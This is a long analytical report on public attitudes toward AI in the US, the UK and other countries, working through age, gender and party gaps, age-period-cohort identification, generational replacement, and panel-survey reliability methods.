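Other British surveys from 2026 also gave mixed results. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the pollster Opinium interviewed separate samples of the public, young people and university students in April. According to King's College London, 41% of the public were afraid of AI and 24% thought it positive for humanity. Bobby Duffy, who co-wrote the report, told Euronews (2026) that young people and students were also watching AI "with more fear than excitement". Teenagers seem calmer. Forrest (2026), in *What UK Teenagers think in 2026*, reports that 66% of 2,087 teenagers weren't worried about AI and 28% were. In the same survey, 51% had used AI for homework or coursework,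 up from 29% in 2023.

A different survey, by Deltapoll for King's College London, found that 52% of UK adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023. ONS recorded a larger rise of 10 points over a similar period, from a much lower starting level.

### Young men in other countries

In Britain, as in the United States, men are more favourable to AI than women. In June 2026, 41% of men and 31% of women told the ONS that AI would benefit them. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that six in ten male students in the King's survey thought AI was good for humanity, compared with four in ten female students. Among the general public, 30% of men and 18% of women thought so. Britain has the same gender gap but different parties, so American party politics probably doesn't cause it.

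Young men have also moved to the right in some other countries. In South Korea's 2022 presidential election, most men in their twenties voted for the conservative candidate and most women of that age voted for his main opponent. In Germany's 2025 election, young men were more likely than young women to vote for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). None of the cross-national studies covered here tests whether this shift is related to AI. There is no obvious link in South Korea, which had one of the sharpest political splits between young men and women but the lowest level of concern about AI in Pew's survey.

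### Age, ideology and support for regulation

The largest recent academic study found that support for regulating AI rises with age. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, about 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and most leaned towards agreement in every country.

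The two political scientists then used a regression to separate the influences on each person's score. Each older age group scored higher on average than people aged 18 to 34 in the same country who matched them on education, income, perceived risk, knowledge of AI, ideology and other characteristics. Support also rose with education, income, knowledge of AI and the belief that AI is risky. Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government made a detectable difference.

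This conflicts with the worry among young Americans less than it seems to. The regression holds perceived risk constant, so it compares younger and older people who think AI is equally dangerous. If young people in some country came to see AI as riskier, their support for regulation could rise to match that of older people without any change in the age coefficient. People can also fear AI without expecting a regulator to help. Bogus respondents could also distort the figures for young people, because the survey company, Dynata, recruits volunteers online.

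Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. Proposals that put safety first won about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Again, left-wing and right-wing respondents did not differ.

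The lack of a link with ideology is surprising, because NatCen (2025), writing about attitudes to AI in Britain, cites earlier research in which political orientation strongly predicted views on technology. Pooling seven countries may partly explain the result. If, say, the left wanted more regulation in the United States and the right wanted more in Brazil, the two would cancel out in a single coefficient. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in China and Germany. But the result matches American polls too, in which the parties' supporters hold similar views on rules for AI unless a question mentions the administration in office.

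Support for military AI does vary with political outlook. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that hawkish respondents, those readier to see force used in international disputes, were more supportive of it. Seeing AI as beneficial was an even stronger predictor of support. Generation Z's opposition to military AI in the United States may therefore reflect its opinion of AI more, and its opinion of the armed forces less, than it first appears.

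Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that age is among the traits researchers most often connect with attitudes to AI, but that its effect varies with the setting and the type of AI. Of these studies, 28% concerned the United States. The search ended in March 2025, so the review mostly covers opinion before young Americans' attitudes shifted most sharply, and it can't establish how age affects attitudes now.

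### Trust in one's own government

Party is tied much more closely to whether people trust their own country to regulate AI than to whether they think AI needs rules. Across Pew's 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively and 32% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, with the United States at 44%. Several of the countries with the least trust, such as Greece, Italy and Brazil, also had some of the highest levels of worry about AI. Worry was just as high in Australia, but 65% of people there trusted their country to regulate AI.

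In most of the countries Pew surveyed, supporters of the governing party or coalition were more likely than other people to trust their country to regulate AI. The split between Republicans and Democrats on the same question is therefore normal in a democracy, and would probably have appeared in some form under any president. The survey can't show how quickly this gap in trust reverses in other countries when power changes hands, because Pew asked people there only once.

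Trust in a country to regulate AI is also related to how people feel about the technology. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Young people aren't consistently the most trusting. In August 2025, 27% of Britons under 30 trusted their government to use AI for some of its tasks, compared with 38% of those aged 30 to 49 and a quarter of those aged 50 and over.

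### How far American politics travels

Comparisons with other countries cannot isolate Trump's influence, because he affects people there too. In 15 of Pew's countries, people on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI more than people on the left did. In Australia the gap was 38 points (53% to 15%), wider than the 25-point gap between conservatives and liberals in the United States. Turkey was the only country where people on the left were more trusting.

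Right-wing populists in Europe also generally trusted the United States on AI more than other Europeans did, and the European Union less. In Germany, 43% of people with a favourable view of the AfD trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78% of those with an unfavourable view. Pew's interviews outside the United States began 12 days before Trump's inauguration and ended in late April, so some of these answers may reflect views of the United States from before he took office.

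American decisions about AI also make news in Europe. Euronews reports that "QuitGPT", a campaign to boycott ChatGPT, surged after ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, agreed in February 2026 to let the US military use its technology. Some of the new wariness in Britain could therefore be a reaction to Trump and the companies around him, even though Britain has had a Labour government since July 2024.

The British figures suggest that American party politics does not fully explain growing concern about AI. Britons' belief that AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose by 13 points in less than two years, although they have no Republican or Democratic loyalty to follow. Worry about jobs is an alternative explanation that applies in both countries. The proportion of British adults who called employment an important issue rose from 31% in June 2024 to 54% in June 2026, and almost half of those under 50 thought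 AI could put their own job at risk.

Young Americans have become more pessimistic about AI than their elders, but young Britons have not. Trump could be the reason, but it could equally be a weaker job market for graduates, campaigns against data centres or differences in the questions pollsters ask. Two countries are too few to tell which explanation is right. Australia and Canada would be the most useful additions, since their young adults' views were closest to those of young Americans in 2025. If Pew repeats its question there and finds that the young have also become more pessimistic than the old, Trump is unlikely to be the main cause.

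## What repeated surveys can show about ageing, generations and party switching

A group's average opinion of AI can change between surveys because its members changed their minds or because people joined and left the group. Pew doesn't calculate how much of the change in concern about AI this turnover could explain, but by a rough estimate from its published percentages, turnover could explain only a small part of the largest changes.

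### Why age, date and generation overlap

Opinion about AI could vary with age or over time for three reasons. People may grow warier of new technology as they get older (an ageing effect). An event such as the release of ChatGPT may alarm everyone at once (a period effect). Or people who started work in a bad year for graduates may distrust AI for the rest of their lives (a cohort effect).

Surveys can't fully separate the effects of age, generation and survey year, because a person's birth year equals the survey year minus their age. Bell (2020) points out in *Age Period Cohort analysis* that none of the three can change while the other two stay constant. For example, people of the same age in the same year always belong to the same generation, so a survey can't compare generations while holding both age and year constant.

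Suppose that all three effects follow straight lines:

concern = constant + a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

Age minus survey year plus birth year is always zero. An analyst can therefore add any number to the age effect, subtract it from the period effect and add it to the cohort effect without changing any prediction. In Bell's example, setting all three effects to 1 produces exactly the same data as setting the period effect to 2 and the others to zero. Bell calls the full set of equally good answers the "line of solutions".

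Surveys can measure some combinations of the age (a), period (p) and cohort (c) effects. Comparing old and young people in one survey gives a − c. Comparing the same age group at two dates gives p + c. Following one generation over time gives a + p, so Fosse and Winship (2019) warn in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that even panel studies don't solve the problem. A panel can show that people changed their minds, but not whether they did so because they were older or because the world had changed.

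Pew's figures give rough values for these combinations. Concern among all adults rose 15 points between November 2021 and June 2026, or about 3 points a year. Averaged over those two surveys, the oldest group was about 50 years older than the youngest and 8 points more concerned, or about 0.2 points per year of age. The table shows three sets of effects that fit both rates equally well.

| Assumption | Each extra year of age | Each calendar year | Each later year of birth |
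| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation makes no difference | +0.2 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Ageing makes no difference | 0 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| The date makes no difference | +3.2 | 0 | +3.0 |

The data can't rule out the third row, but it is absurd because it implies that ageing from 20 to 70 would raise a person's chance of being concerned by 160 percentage points. If 50 years of ageing can add at most 50 points, which is already generous, then the date must account for at least 2.2 points a year. Fosse and Winship recommend this kind of reasoning, in which an analyst states a limit that most people would accept and works out the remaining range of answers.

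### The assumptions researchers use

Many studies make a stronger assumption and set one of the three trends to zero. The choice can change the result substantially. When Bell assumed no period trend in a study of mental health in Britain, the result was a steady decline throughout life instead of the familiar U-shape, in which people feel worst in middle age.

Others treat neighbouring groups as identical, which makes the equation solvable. Bell gives the example of a tuberculosis study that had medical reasons to assume children aged 5 to 9 and 10 to 14 faced the same risk. Most such assumptions have no comparable justification. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of falling birth rates in Puerto Rico, notes that these assumptions change the estimates and should be based on theory.

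A third approach replaces age, survey year or birth year with the factor believed to explain its effect. An analyst who thought the survey year mattered only because of the job market could use the unemployment rate instead. This works if unemployment captures the whole effect of the year. It clearly wouldn't for attitudes to AI, because the years since 2021 have also brought ChatGPT and a change of president.

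Some statistical methods seem to need no assumption, but their merits are disputed, and Bell argues that they contain a hidden assumption. The "intrinsic estimator", for example, picks the point on the line of solutions closest to zero for all three effects. Another popular method, the hierarchical model, usually amounts to assuming no trend between generations, so using it to find out whether young voters are a distinctive generation would largely assume the answer.

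Sudden changes are easier to explain than steady trends. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) shows that only the straight-line parts of age, period and cohort effects are inseparable, and departures from a straight line can be estimated without an extra assumption. One example is the jump in concern at every age after ChatGPT's release. The two Pew surveys were only about eight months apart, so less than one of the youngest group's twelve birth years had aged out of it, and nearly all of the rise must be due to the date.

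The divergence since August 2024 is harder to classify. Concern rose 16 points among young adults and fell 9 points among people aged 50 to 64 over the same two years. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues against modelling age, period and cohort as independent effects that add up. It treats a cohort effect as events affecting people differently depending on their age at the time. On this view, young adults' rising concern about AI may be the start of a cohort effect. It will not be clear whether it lasts until they are in their thirties and forties.

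### How much replacement could explain

The demographer Norman Ryder pointed out in 1965 that opinion in a society can change a great deal even if no individual's does. The average moves as older people die and younger people reach adulthood. This happens much faster in an age group than in the whole population, because people leave the group when they get too old for it.

Pew's youngest group covers twelve birth years. Between 2021 and 2026 about five of them were replaced, as people in their late twenties passed 30 and teenagers turned 18. Concern in the group rose from 31% to 55%. If the seven birth years that remained had stayed at 31%, the newcomers would have had to be about 89% concerned:

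7/12 × 31 + 5/12 × 89 ≈ 55

No group of any kind in Pew's published results comes close to 89%, so most of the rise must have another cause.

This calculation assumes that in 2021 the people who later left the group were as concerned as those who stayed, which may not be true. If 40% of the stayers, then aged 18 to 24, were already concerned, about 18% of the leavers must have been, and it would be enough for 76% of newcomers to be concerned. Regardless of how concern was split between stayers and leavers, the share concerned would have to be 58 points higher among newcomers than among the people they replaced, because newcomers make up only five-twelfths of the group.

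The same method works for other groups and dates.

| Age group | Period | Change in concern | Birth years replaced | How newcomers would have to differ from leavers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 2021–2026 | +24 | 5 of 12 | 58 points more concerned |
| 18–29 | 2024–2026 | +16 | 2 of 12 | 96 points more concerned |
| 30–49 | 2021–2026 | +17 | 5 of 20 | 68 points more concerned |
| 50–64 | 2023–2026 | −12 | 3 of 15 | 60 points less concerned |

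These figures are rough, since they assume birth years of equal size and ignore sampling error, but no realistic adjustment would make replacement the main explanation. The clearest case is the rise in worry about AI among young adults since 2024. Replacement could explain it only if almost nobody who turned 30 in those two years was worried and almost everybody who turned 18 was.

Concern also rose in all four age groups between 2021 and 2026, by 24, 17, 6 and 16 points from youngest to oldest. Ageing can't explain these rises, because the people in each group are about the same age in every survey. A rise at every age suggests that something changed over those years, though it did not affect all age groups equally.

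People aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were roughly 23 to 34 in 2026. Pew doesn't report their opinions separately, but seven of their twelve birth years were still in the youngest group and five had moved into the next. If they were typical of the groups they were in, about 53% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in 2026, up 22 points from 2021. Most of the change in the youngest group would then have come from people who were already adults in 2021.

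Replacement also makes it risky to treat an age group as a generation. Gizmodo reported that people aged 50 to 64 had moved in the opposite direction from everyone else, and linked them to Generation X while acknowledging that the overlap was incomplete. About 12 of the group's 15 birth years belonged to Generation X in 2026, but only 7 did in 2021 and the rest were baby boomers, so comparing the group across the two surveys partly means comparing different generations.

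### Whether party loyalty follows generations

A generation's party identification can appear to change quickly. *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)* (Nadeem, 2026) gives results by decade of birth from a separate Pew survey, which interviews several thousand randomly chosen adults every year and counts people who lean towards a party with that party. Among people born in the 1990s, Democrats led Republicans by 14 points in 2024, 3 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. Among those born in the 1980s, a 5-point Republican lead in 2024 became a 9-point Democratic lead in 2026.

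Pew has no 2024 figure for people born in the 2000s because too many of them were still children, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate. That year, 47% of all adults under 30 were Republicans, compared with 39% of those born in the 1990s. If adults under 30 who were born in the 1990s matched the rest of that decade's group, about 53% of adults born in the 2000s would have been Republicans. The figure was 42% in 2025 and 37% in 2026.

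Some of that 16-point fall is probably due to chance, because the samples of young adults are small. But a cohort effect should last, and this generation's loyalty to the Republican Party, if it existed, lasted about a year. The party figures and the swings in young men's votes in 2024 and 2026 are more consistent with a reaction to whoever is in office than with a cohort effect.

### How party switching can move an average

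Suppose there are 90 Republicans, of whom 60% are concerned about AI, and 20 more people join the party, of whom 30% are concerned. The group now has 110 members, 60 of whom are concerned, so the share has fallen from 60% to 54.5% even though nobody has changed their mind. A pollster who saw only the two percentages might report this composition effect as Republicans warming to AI.

Anderson and Bishop reported that the share of Republicans who were concerned fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025. Newcomers to the party could have produced this fall alone, but only in very large numbers. Even if none of them were concerned, they would have to make up 15% of Republicans by 2025. If 42% of them were concerned, the average for young adults in 2023, they would have to make up 53%.

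People leaving a party can also change its average level of concern. If departures alone had caused the fall among Republicans, and everyone who left had been concerned, 18% of the Republicans of 2023 would have had to leave. Joining and leaving together can have a larger effect. If equal numbers joined and left, the average would fall by the share of members replaced multiplied by the difference in concern between leavers and newcomers. For example, if 10% of Republicans were replaced, and 70% of the leavers but 40% of the newcomers were concerned, the average would fall by 3 points, a third of the actual fall.

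Republicans made up 45% of adults in 2023 and 46% in 2025, according to Nadeem's figures. Large numbers of people could still have joined and left the party, because a yearly survey with new respondents shows only the net change. Growth among the young made almost no difference to the party's average level of concern. The Republican share of adults under 30 rose by 5 points in those two years. If under-30s are a fifth of all adults, the additional young Republicans were about 2% of the party, and even if none of them were worried, they would have lowered the share of Republicans who are worried by little more than 1 point. Most of the fall in Republican concern therefore probably came from Republicans who changed their minds, although only data that follow individuals could confirm this.

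Changes in who identifies with each party may matter more for the 2026 polls, in which Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. The Republican share of adults fell from 47% in 2024 to 43% in 2026, a net loss of about one Republican in twelve. People with weak ties to politics seem to have shifted a great deal. Morris (2026), in *Non-voters lean Democratic again*, reports that non-voters leaned Republican by 4 points in 2024 and Democratic by 12 points in 2026. He attributes this shift to dissatisfaction with whoever is in power.

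If 70% of the people who left the party were concerned about AI, compared with 50% of those who stayed, their departure would have lowered the share of Republicans who were concerned by nearly 2 points. Among adults under 30, the net loss was larger, at about one Republican in five, and the same difference in concern would lower the share by nearly 4 points. Such departures could therefore widen the party gap noticeably, but they would not produce the gap of more than 20 points that some pollsters found in September 2026.

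Young Republicans also became more male. Between 2024 and 2026, the Republican share fell by 17 points among young women and 4 points among young men, although Pew warns that these samples are small. Assuming equal numbers of young men and women, men went from about 55% to 64% of young Republicans. Women are more pessimistic about AI than men, by 8 points in Harvard's question about opportunities. With a gap of that size, the shift towards men would lower measured pessimism among young Republicans by less than 1 point, which is small enough to ignore.

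### Whether party explains the narrowing age gap

The age gap and the party gap both narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Older people are more often Republicans and younger people more often Democrats, so the age gap might have shrunk because Republicans became less worried and Democrats more worried.

Nadeem's table of party by age makes it possible to test this. In 2023, 38% of adults under 30 were Republicans and 55% were Democrats. Among people aged 50 to 64, 47% were Republicans and 44% were Democrats. If everyone had moved exactly as their party did, with Democrats up 5 points and Republicans down 9, and people with no party had stayed put, concern would have changed as follows:

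- under 30: 0.55 × 5 − 0.38 × 9 = −0.7 points
- 50 to 64: 0.44 × 5 − 0.47 × 9 = −2.0 points

The actual changes were +5 and −7 points. Based on party, the gap between the two age groups should have narrowed by about 1 point, but it narrowed by 12. The margin of error on the narrowing is about 7 points, so chance could account for some of the other 11 points, but not all.

The changes in the parties cannot explain why the gap closed by 12 points, because the two age groups are too alike politically. They could have had that effect only if almost everyone under 30 had been a Democrat and almost everyone aged 50 to 64 a Republican.

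The result also means that, in at least one party, young people's views changed differently from those of older people. If young Republicans became 9 points less concerned, as Republicans did overall, then young Democrats must have become about 15 points more concerned, three times the rise among all Democrats. If young Democrats instead moved like their party, then concern must have risen by about 6 points among young Republicans while falling by 9 among all Republicans. The actual changes may lie between these two cases, but Pew hasn't published the figures needed to check.

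Party explains just as little of the age gaps in 2026. In Nadeem's figures, 59% of adults under 30 and 51% of those aged 65 and over were Democrats, excluding people with no party. Multiplying that 8-point difference by the party gap on a question gives the age gap that party alone would create. In Annenberg's summer survey, the party gap on whether AI will be bad for the environment was 21 points, so party alone would create an age gap of less than 2 points, but the actual gap was 32 points. On jobs, party would account for about 1 point of a 19-point gap.

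Pew's weighting by party might also distort its age figures, because it set the party balance for its June 2026 survey using 2025 data. Between 2025 and 2026, the Democratic share of young adults rose by 5 points and the Republican share fell by 5. If young Democrats were 15 points more likely to be worried than young Republicans, correcting the balance would raise the share of young adults who are worried by less than 1 point.

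### Studies that include age and party together

A regression can estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant, which is a more direct test than multiplying averages. Few published regressions on American opinion about AI include both age and party. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) surveyed 1,330 adults in May 2024 and combined eight worries about AI, from election fakes to robot carers, into a score from 1 to 7. After accounting for sex, education, income, religion, use of AI and several attitudes to science and innovation, it found that Republicans scored 0.03 higher than people with no party, and Democrats 0.01 lower. Both differences are well within the standard error of 0.09. Women scored 0.27 higher than men.

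Party may still have mattered, because the model holds constant whether people think Silicon Valley should be free to innovate, and party loyalty could affect worry about AI by changing that view. The respondents came from a commercial panel that did not recruit at random, and the survey took place before Trump returned to office and the parties diverged. Palm and colleagues recorded respondents' ages, but their table of results has no row for age.

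Rethink Priorities, a think tank, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and reported the results separately by age and by party. Adults aged 65 and over agreed most with statements about AI's dangers, and people aged 18 to 24 were among the few groups mildly in favour of speeding up its development. Democrats agreed with the warnings more than Republicans did. Young adults were slightly more Democratic than older ones that year, so party should have made them more worried. Something other than party must explain why they were less worried, and the age gap would probably have been slightly wider among people of the same party.

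Politics played a larger role in a German study. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews conducted in June 2023 with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. They used a Bayesian network, a model that learns from the data which answers depend on which others. Both age and political orientation influenced attitudes to regulation, and support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate. The model could not detect whether opinions about AI affected how people intended to vote, because Cremaschi and colleagues built it to exclude that effect.

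Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, by contrast, found no link with ideology. Besides their pooling of countries, the German question's yes-or-no format may explain the difference, since it could not measure how strongly people agreed. Both studies concern rules for AI rather than fear of it.

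## Panel studies and experiments on how firmly opinions are held

Most of the rise in worry about AI since 2021 came from people changing their answers, because too few people joined or left each group to account for it. But people can change their answers without changing their opinions. Someone who has never thought about AI regulation may tell a pollster in March that the government has done too little and in July that it has done about the right amount, though nothing in between changed their mind. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about how common such answers are, and their competing explanations lead to different forecasts of attitudes to AI.

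### Five accounts of why answers change

In the late 1950s, researchers interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that, on a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by flipping a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate had no real opinion on these issues and answered because an interviewer had asked.

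His main evidence was that people's answers in the third interview could be predicted equally well from the first interview or the second. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the first interview should have been the worse predictor, because more time had passed. The only plausible mixture of people that fitted this was a "hard core" whose opinions never changed and a remainder who answered at random. On a simple version of this model, 30% of people would have to belong to the hard core to produce 13 matches in 20, since half of the other 70% would match by chance.

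The model fitted almost perfectly on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power, and somewhat less well on other issues. Party loyalty was far more stable than any policy opinion. People who had raised an issue themselves during the interviews also gave stable answers about it, and Converse called each such group an "issue public". None of the eight issue publics he described included a clear majority of the electorate.

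The question of whether the government should regulate AI companies closely resembles the one that drew the most random answers. But Converse also thought that people could learn very quickly which side an issue belonged to if the link was simple enough. In 1960 the five words "The Democratic candidate is Catholic" were enough to make religion matter to voters who followed politics very little. A link as simple as "Trump likes AI" could do the same for AI.

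Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistent answers to the questions. A person with a steady, moderate view has to fit it to a vague statement and a few answer options, and may choose a different option each time. Once he allowed for this vagueness, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. He also found only slight differences between kinds of people in how well they understood the questions, which is a problem for Converse's account, because it implies that well-informed people should be far more consistent. Converse's team had also needed to rewrite its questions for members of Congress, because the simple wording made them hard to answer.

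Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, objected to both accounts. Measurement error often makes up half or more of the variation in people's answers, and they argued that calling it "error" doesn't explain where it comes from. In their view, most people have reasons, or "considerations", for both sides of an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. In interviews they cite, a man named Vincent Sartori had many conflicting opinions about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich mostly didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats".

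The order of questions can change people's answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States when they were asked that question first. Among a random half who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia, 73% said they would, because the earlier question had made them think about fairness.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel studies to test whether voters choose politicians who agree with them. He found that voters more often chose a politician first and adopted the politician's position later. In the 2000 presidential campaign, for example, George W. Bush's supporters moved towards his plan to invest Social Security money in the stock market once it became prominent.

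Christopher Wlezien, in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), found that the public moved against policy. As government spending on defence rose, for example, people's appetite for more of it fell. His model can be written as:

preference for more = level people want − level they think they have

A Republican's answer to a poll question about AI regulation can reverse even if the amount of regulation he wants stays the same. Suppose he wants it at level 3 on a ten-point scale. He will tell a pollster there is too much regulation if he thinks Biden's policy was at level 4, and too little if he thinks Trump has cut it to 2. But he has to notice the policy change, which is doubtful when most people had heard little or nothing about Trump's September summit.

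| Account | What it predicts for opinion about AI after January 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Converse | Individuals' answers vary at random and group averages barely move, until people learn which party AI "belongs" to |
| Achen | Most people's underlying views are steady, so a large shift in a group's average is a real change |
| Zaller and Feldman | Answers follow recent news and the wording of the question, so naming the government brings out feelings about Trump |
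| Lenz | Trump's supporters warm to AI and his opponents cool, while few people change their vote because of AI |
| Wlezien | As the government loosens its rules, supporters of both parties become likelier to want stricter ones |

Regulation is the most useful subject for comparing Lenz's and Wlezien's accounts because they make opposite predictions about Republicans. Trump tried to block state AI laws, first through Congress and then by executive order. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes polling in which 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Either most Republicans had not heard Trump's position or it had not persuaded them. The institute campaigns for AI safety, but even if its polling understated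 Republican support for the ban by 15 points, that support would be only 35%.

### Separating unreliable answers from real change

If many people give a different answer to the same question in a second interview, the two interviews alone can't show why. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise proposed a solution that requires a third interview. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* explains it step by step.

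The method uses correlations, which run from 0 when one answer is no guide to the other to 1 when people keep exactly the same positions relative to each other. It assumes that each answer is a person's true opinion plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from true differences between people. Stability is the correlation between people's true opinions at two dates. The correlations between answers at interviews 1, 2 and 3 are then:

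r12 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2

r23 = reliability × stability from 2 to 3

r13 = reliability × stability from 1 to 2 × stability from 2 to 3

Error affects each pair of answers equally, however far apart the interviews are, while real changes of mind accumulate. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

reliability = r12 × r23 / r13

Suppose that a panel study asks about AI three times, four months apart, and that the correlations are 0.5 between neighbouring interviews and 0.4 between the first and third. Reliability is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 0.625, so 37.5% of the variation in answers is noise. Stability between neighbouring interviews is 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.8. A pollster who stopped after two interviews would have only the 0.5, which fits very different stories:

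| Story | Reliability | Stability over four months | Correlation expected between interviews 1 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect answers, rapidly changing opinions | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Some of both | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Noisy answers, fixed opinions | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

Converse's data resembled the last row, with the correlation no lower over the longer gap. Heise's method can show that half the variation is noise, but not whether the noise comes from people without opinions or from unclear questions, so it supports Converse and Achen equally.

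The two examples in Valera's article show how much the third interview can matter. A test given to 74 adults before and after a course on family planning had a three-wave reliability estimate of 0.98, although the before and after scores correlated only 0.59. The correlation was low because people had learned different amounts on the course. The second example, a scale of environmental attitudes given to 30 school pupils, produced a stability above 1, which is impossible. Samples of that size are too small for the method.

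Heise's method also assumes that reliability is the same at every interview. David and James Wiley pointed out that this can fail even if people answer as carefully as before, and they assumed instead that the amount of error stays constant. If the variance of true opinions is 5 and that of error is 3, reliability is 5/8, or 0.625. If Democrats and Republicans then move apart on AI and the variance of true opinions grows to 7, reliability rises to 7/10, or 0.7. When the parties may be moving apart, the Wileys' version is safer. Neither version works well when people remember their last answer and repeat it, which makes opinions look more reliable and less stable than they are.

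### The same people, four months apart

The best American data on individual change come from two surveys that the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran in 2026. It interviewed 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Averaging the changes in these people's answers gives narrower margins of error than comparing two separate samples.

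| Answer | Change between the full samples | Average change among the 1,241 | 95% range for the 1,241 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opposes data centres in own area | +11.8 | +12.5 | +9.0 to +16.1 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | +2.5 | +3.4 | −0.3 to +7.1 |
| AI will be bad for the US | −2.4 | −1.4 | −5.1 to +2.3 |

The rise in opposition to data centres is at least as large among people who took part in both surveys, so it came from people changing their answers. The other two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. Annenberg doesn't publish how individuals' answers changed by age or party, but it gives each group's answers in both surveys, shown here in percentages from spring to summer.

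| Group | AI will be bad for the US | Too little regulation | Opposes data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 45 → 41 | 77 → 80 | 57 → 69 |
| Republicans | 38 → 36 | 53 → 58 | 39 → 54 |
| 18–29 | 53 → 47 | 70 → 74 | 58 → 70 |
| 30–49 | 47 → 42 | 57 → 64 | 52 → 60 |
| 50–64 | 36 → 40 | 65 → 67 | 45 → 58 |
| 65 and over | 32 → 30 | 73 → 70 | 41 → 57 |

Because most respondents were the same people each time, the margin of error for a change is probably about 5 points for Democrats, 6 for Republicans and 9 for young adults. Opposition to data centres grew by more than the margin of error in all six groups. On the other two questions, only one of the twelve changes was near the margin, a 7-point rise on regulation among people aged 30 to 49, and one such result in twelve is unsurprising. Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on regulation, as Wlezien's account predicts,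 but the changes were too small to be much evidence for it.

Group averages can stay steady while many individuals change their answers. In a 1980 panel cited by Zaller and Feldman, the share of Americans who wanted to cooperate with Russia changed by about 2 points between January and June, although only half of respondents gave the same answer both times. Annenberg measured this kind of movement with correlations, which were 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, 0.55 for local data centres and 0.66 for how often people used AI.

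If the answers contained no measurement error, a correlation of 0.64 after four months would mean that views were changing rapidly. At that rate, the correlation would fall to 0.26 after a year and 0.07 after two, so people's views of AI in 2026 would barely predict their views in 2028. Even the least stable opinions in Converse's panel were more stable than that over two years. Much of the change in Annenberg's panel is therefore probably measurement error, and views of AI's effects are steadier than the raw answers suggest. A third round of interviews would make it possible to estimate how much of the change is error.

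Correlations don't measure change that everyone makes together. If each person had become slightly more opposed to data centres by the same amount, the average would have moved but the correlation would have been 1. On the data centre question, average opinion shifted a lot in one direction, and many people also changed position relative to one another. Both changes would be expected when people are forming an opinion about something they had barely considered, as campaigns against data centres reach more towns.

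Answers can also change over four months because of the time of year. The share of young adults who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 25% in spring to 14% in summer, probably because many had finished their term's coursework, not because they had lost interest in chatbots. Surveys that include students are best compared with others from the same time of year, as Pew's June surveys can be.

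### Other panels

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed a much smaller panel, questioning the same 114 people repeatedly over more than a year. Their reported dependence on AI rose, while both their positive and their negative attitudes weakened, possibly because they had got used to it. An average can therefore fall because feelings weaken, even if people have not turned against AI. With so few respondents and no breakdown by age or party, the results cannot show much about young Americans as a group.

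The *Database API Reference* from IWM Tübingen, a research institute that studies how people learn with media, describes a longer German dataset with six waves. It repeats a 12-item scale of general attitudes to AI. Scales like this reduce the measurement error that worried Achen. If one question has a reliability of 0.625, averaging two equally good questions raises it to 0.77, and averaging four raises it to 0.87. American pollsters mostly rely on single questions, so even a well-designed panel study using their questions would contain more error than necessary.

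Pew could learn the most from its existing data, because it has asked its standing panel about concern and excitement over AI six times. *Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) checked nine AI topics across four of Pew's surveys from 2021 to 2024 and found that only two, including this one, appeared in three surveys. The rest appeared in two, too few for Heise's method. Pew could calculate how many young adults in each party who answered the concern question in 2024, 2025 and 2026 moved from "equally concerned and excited" to "more concerned". The main obstacle is sample size, because Pew invites only some of its panellists to each survey.

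### What experiments show about party cues

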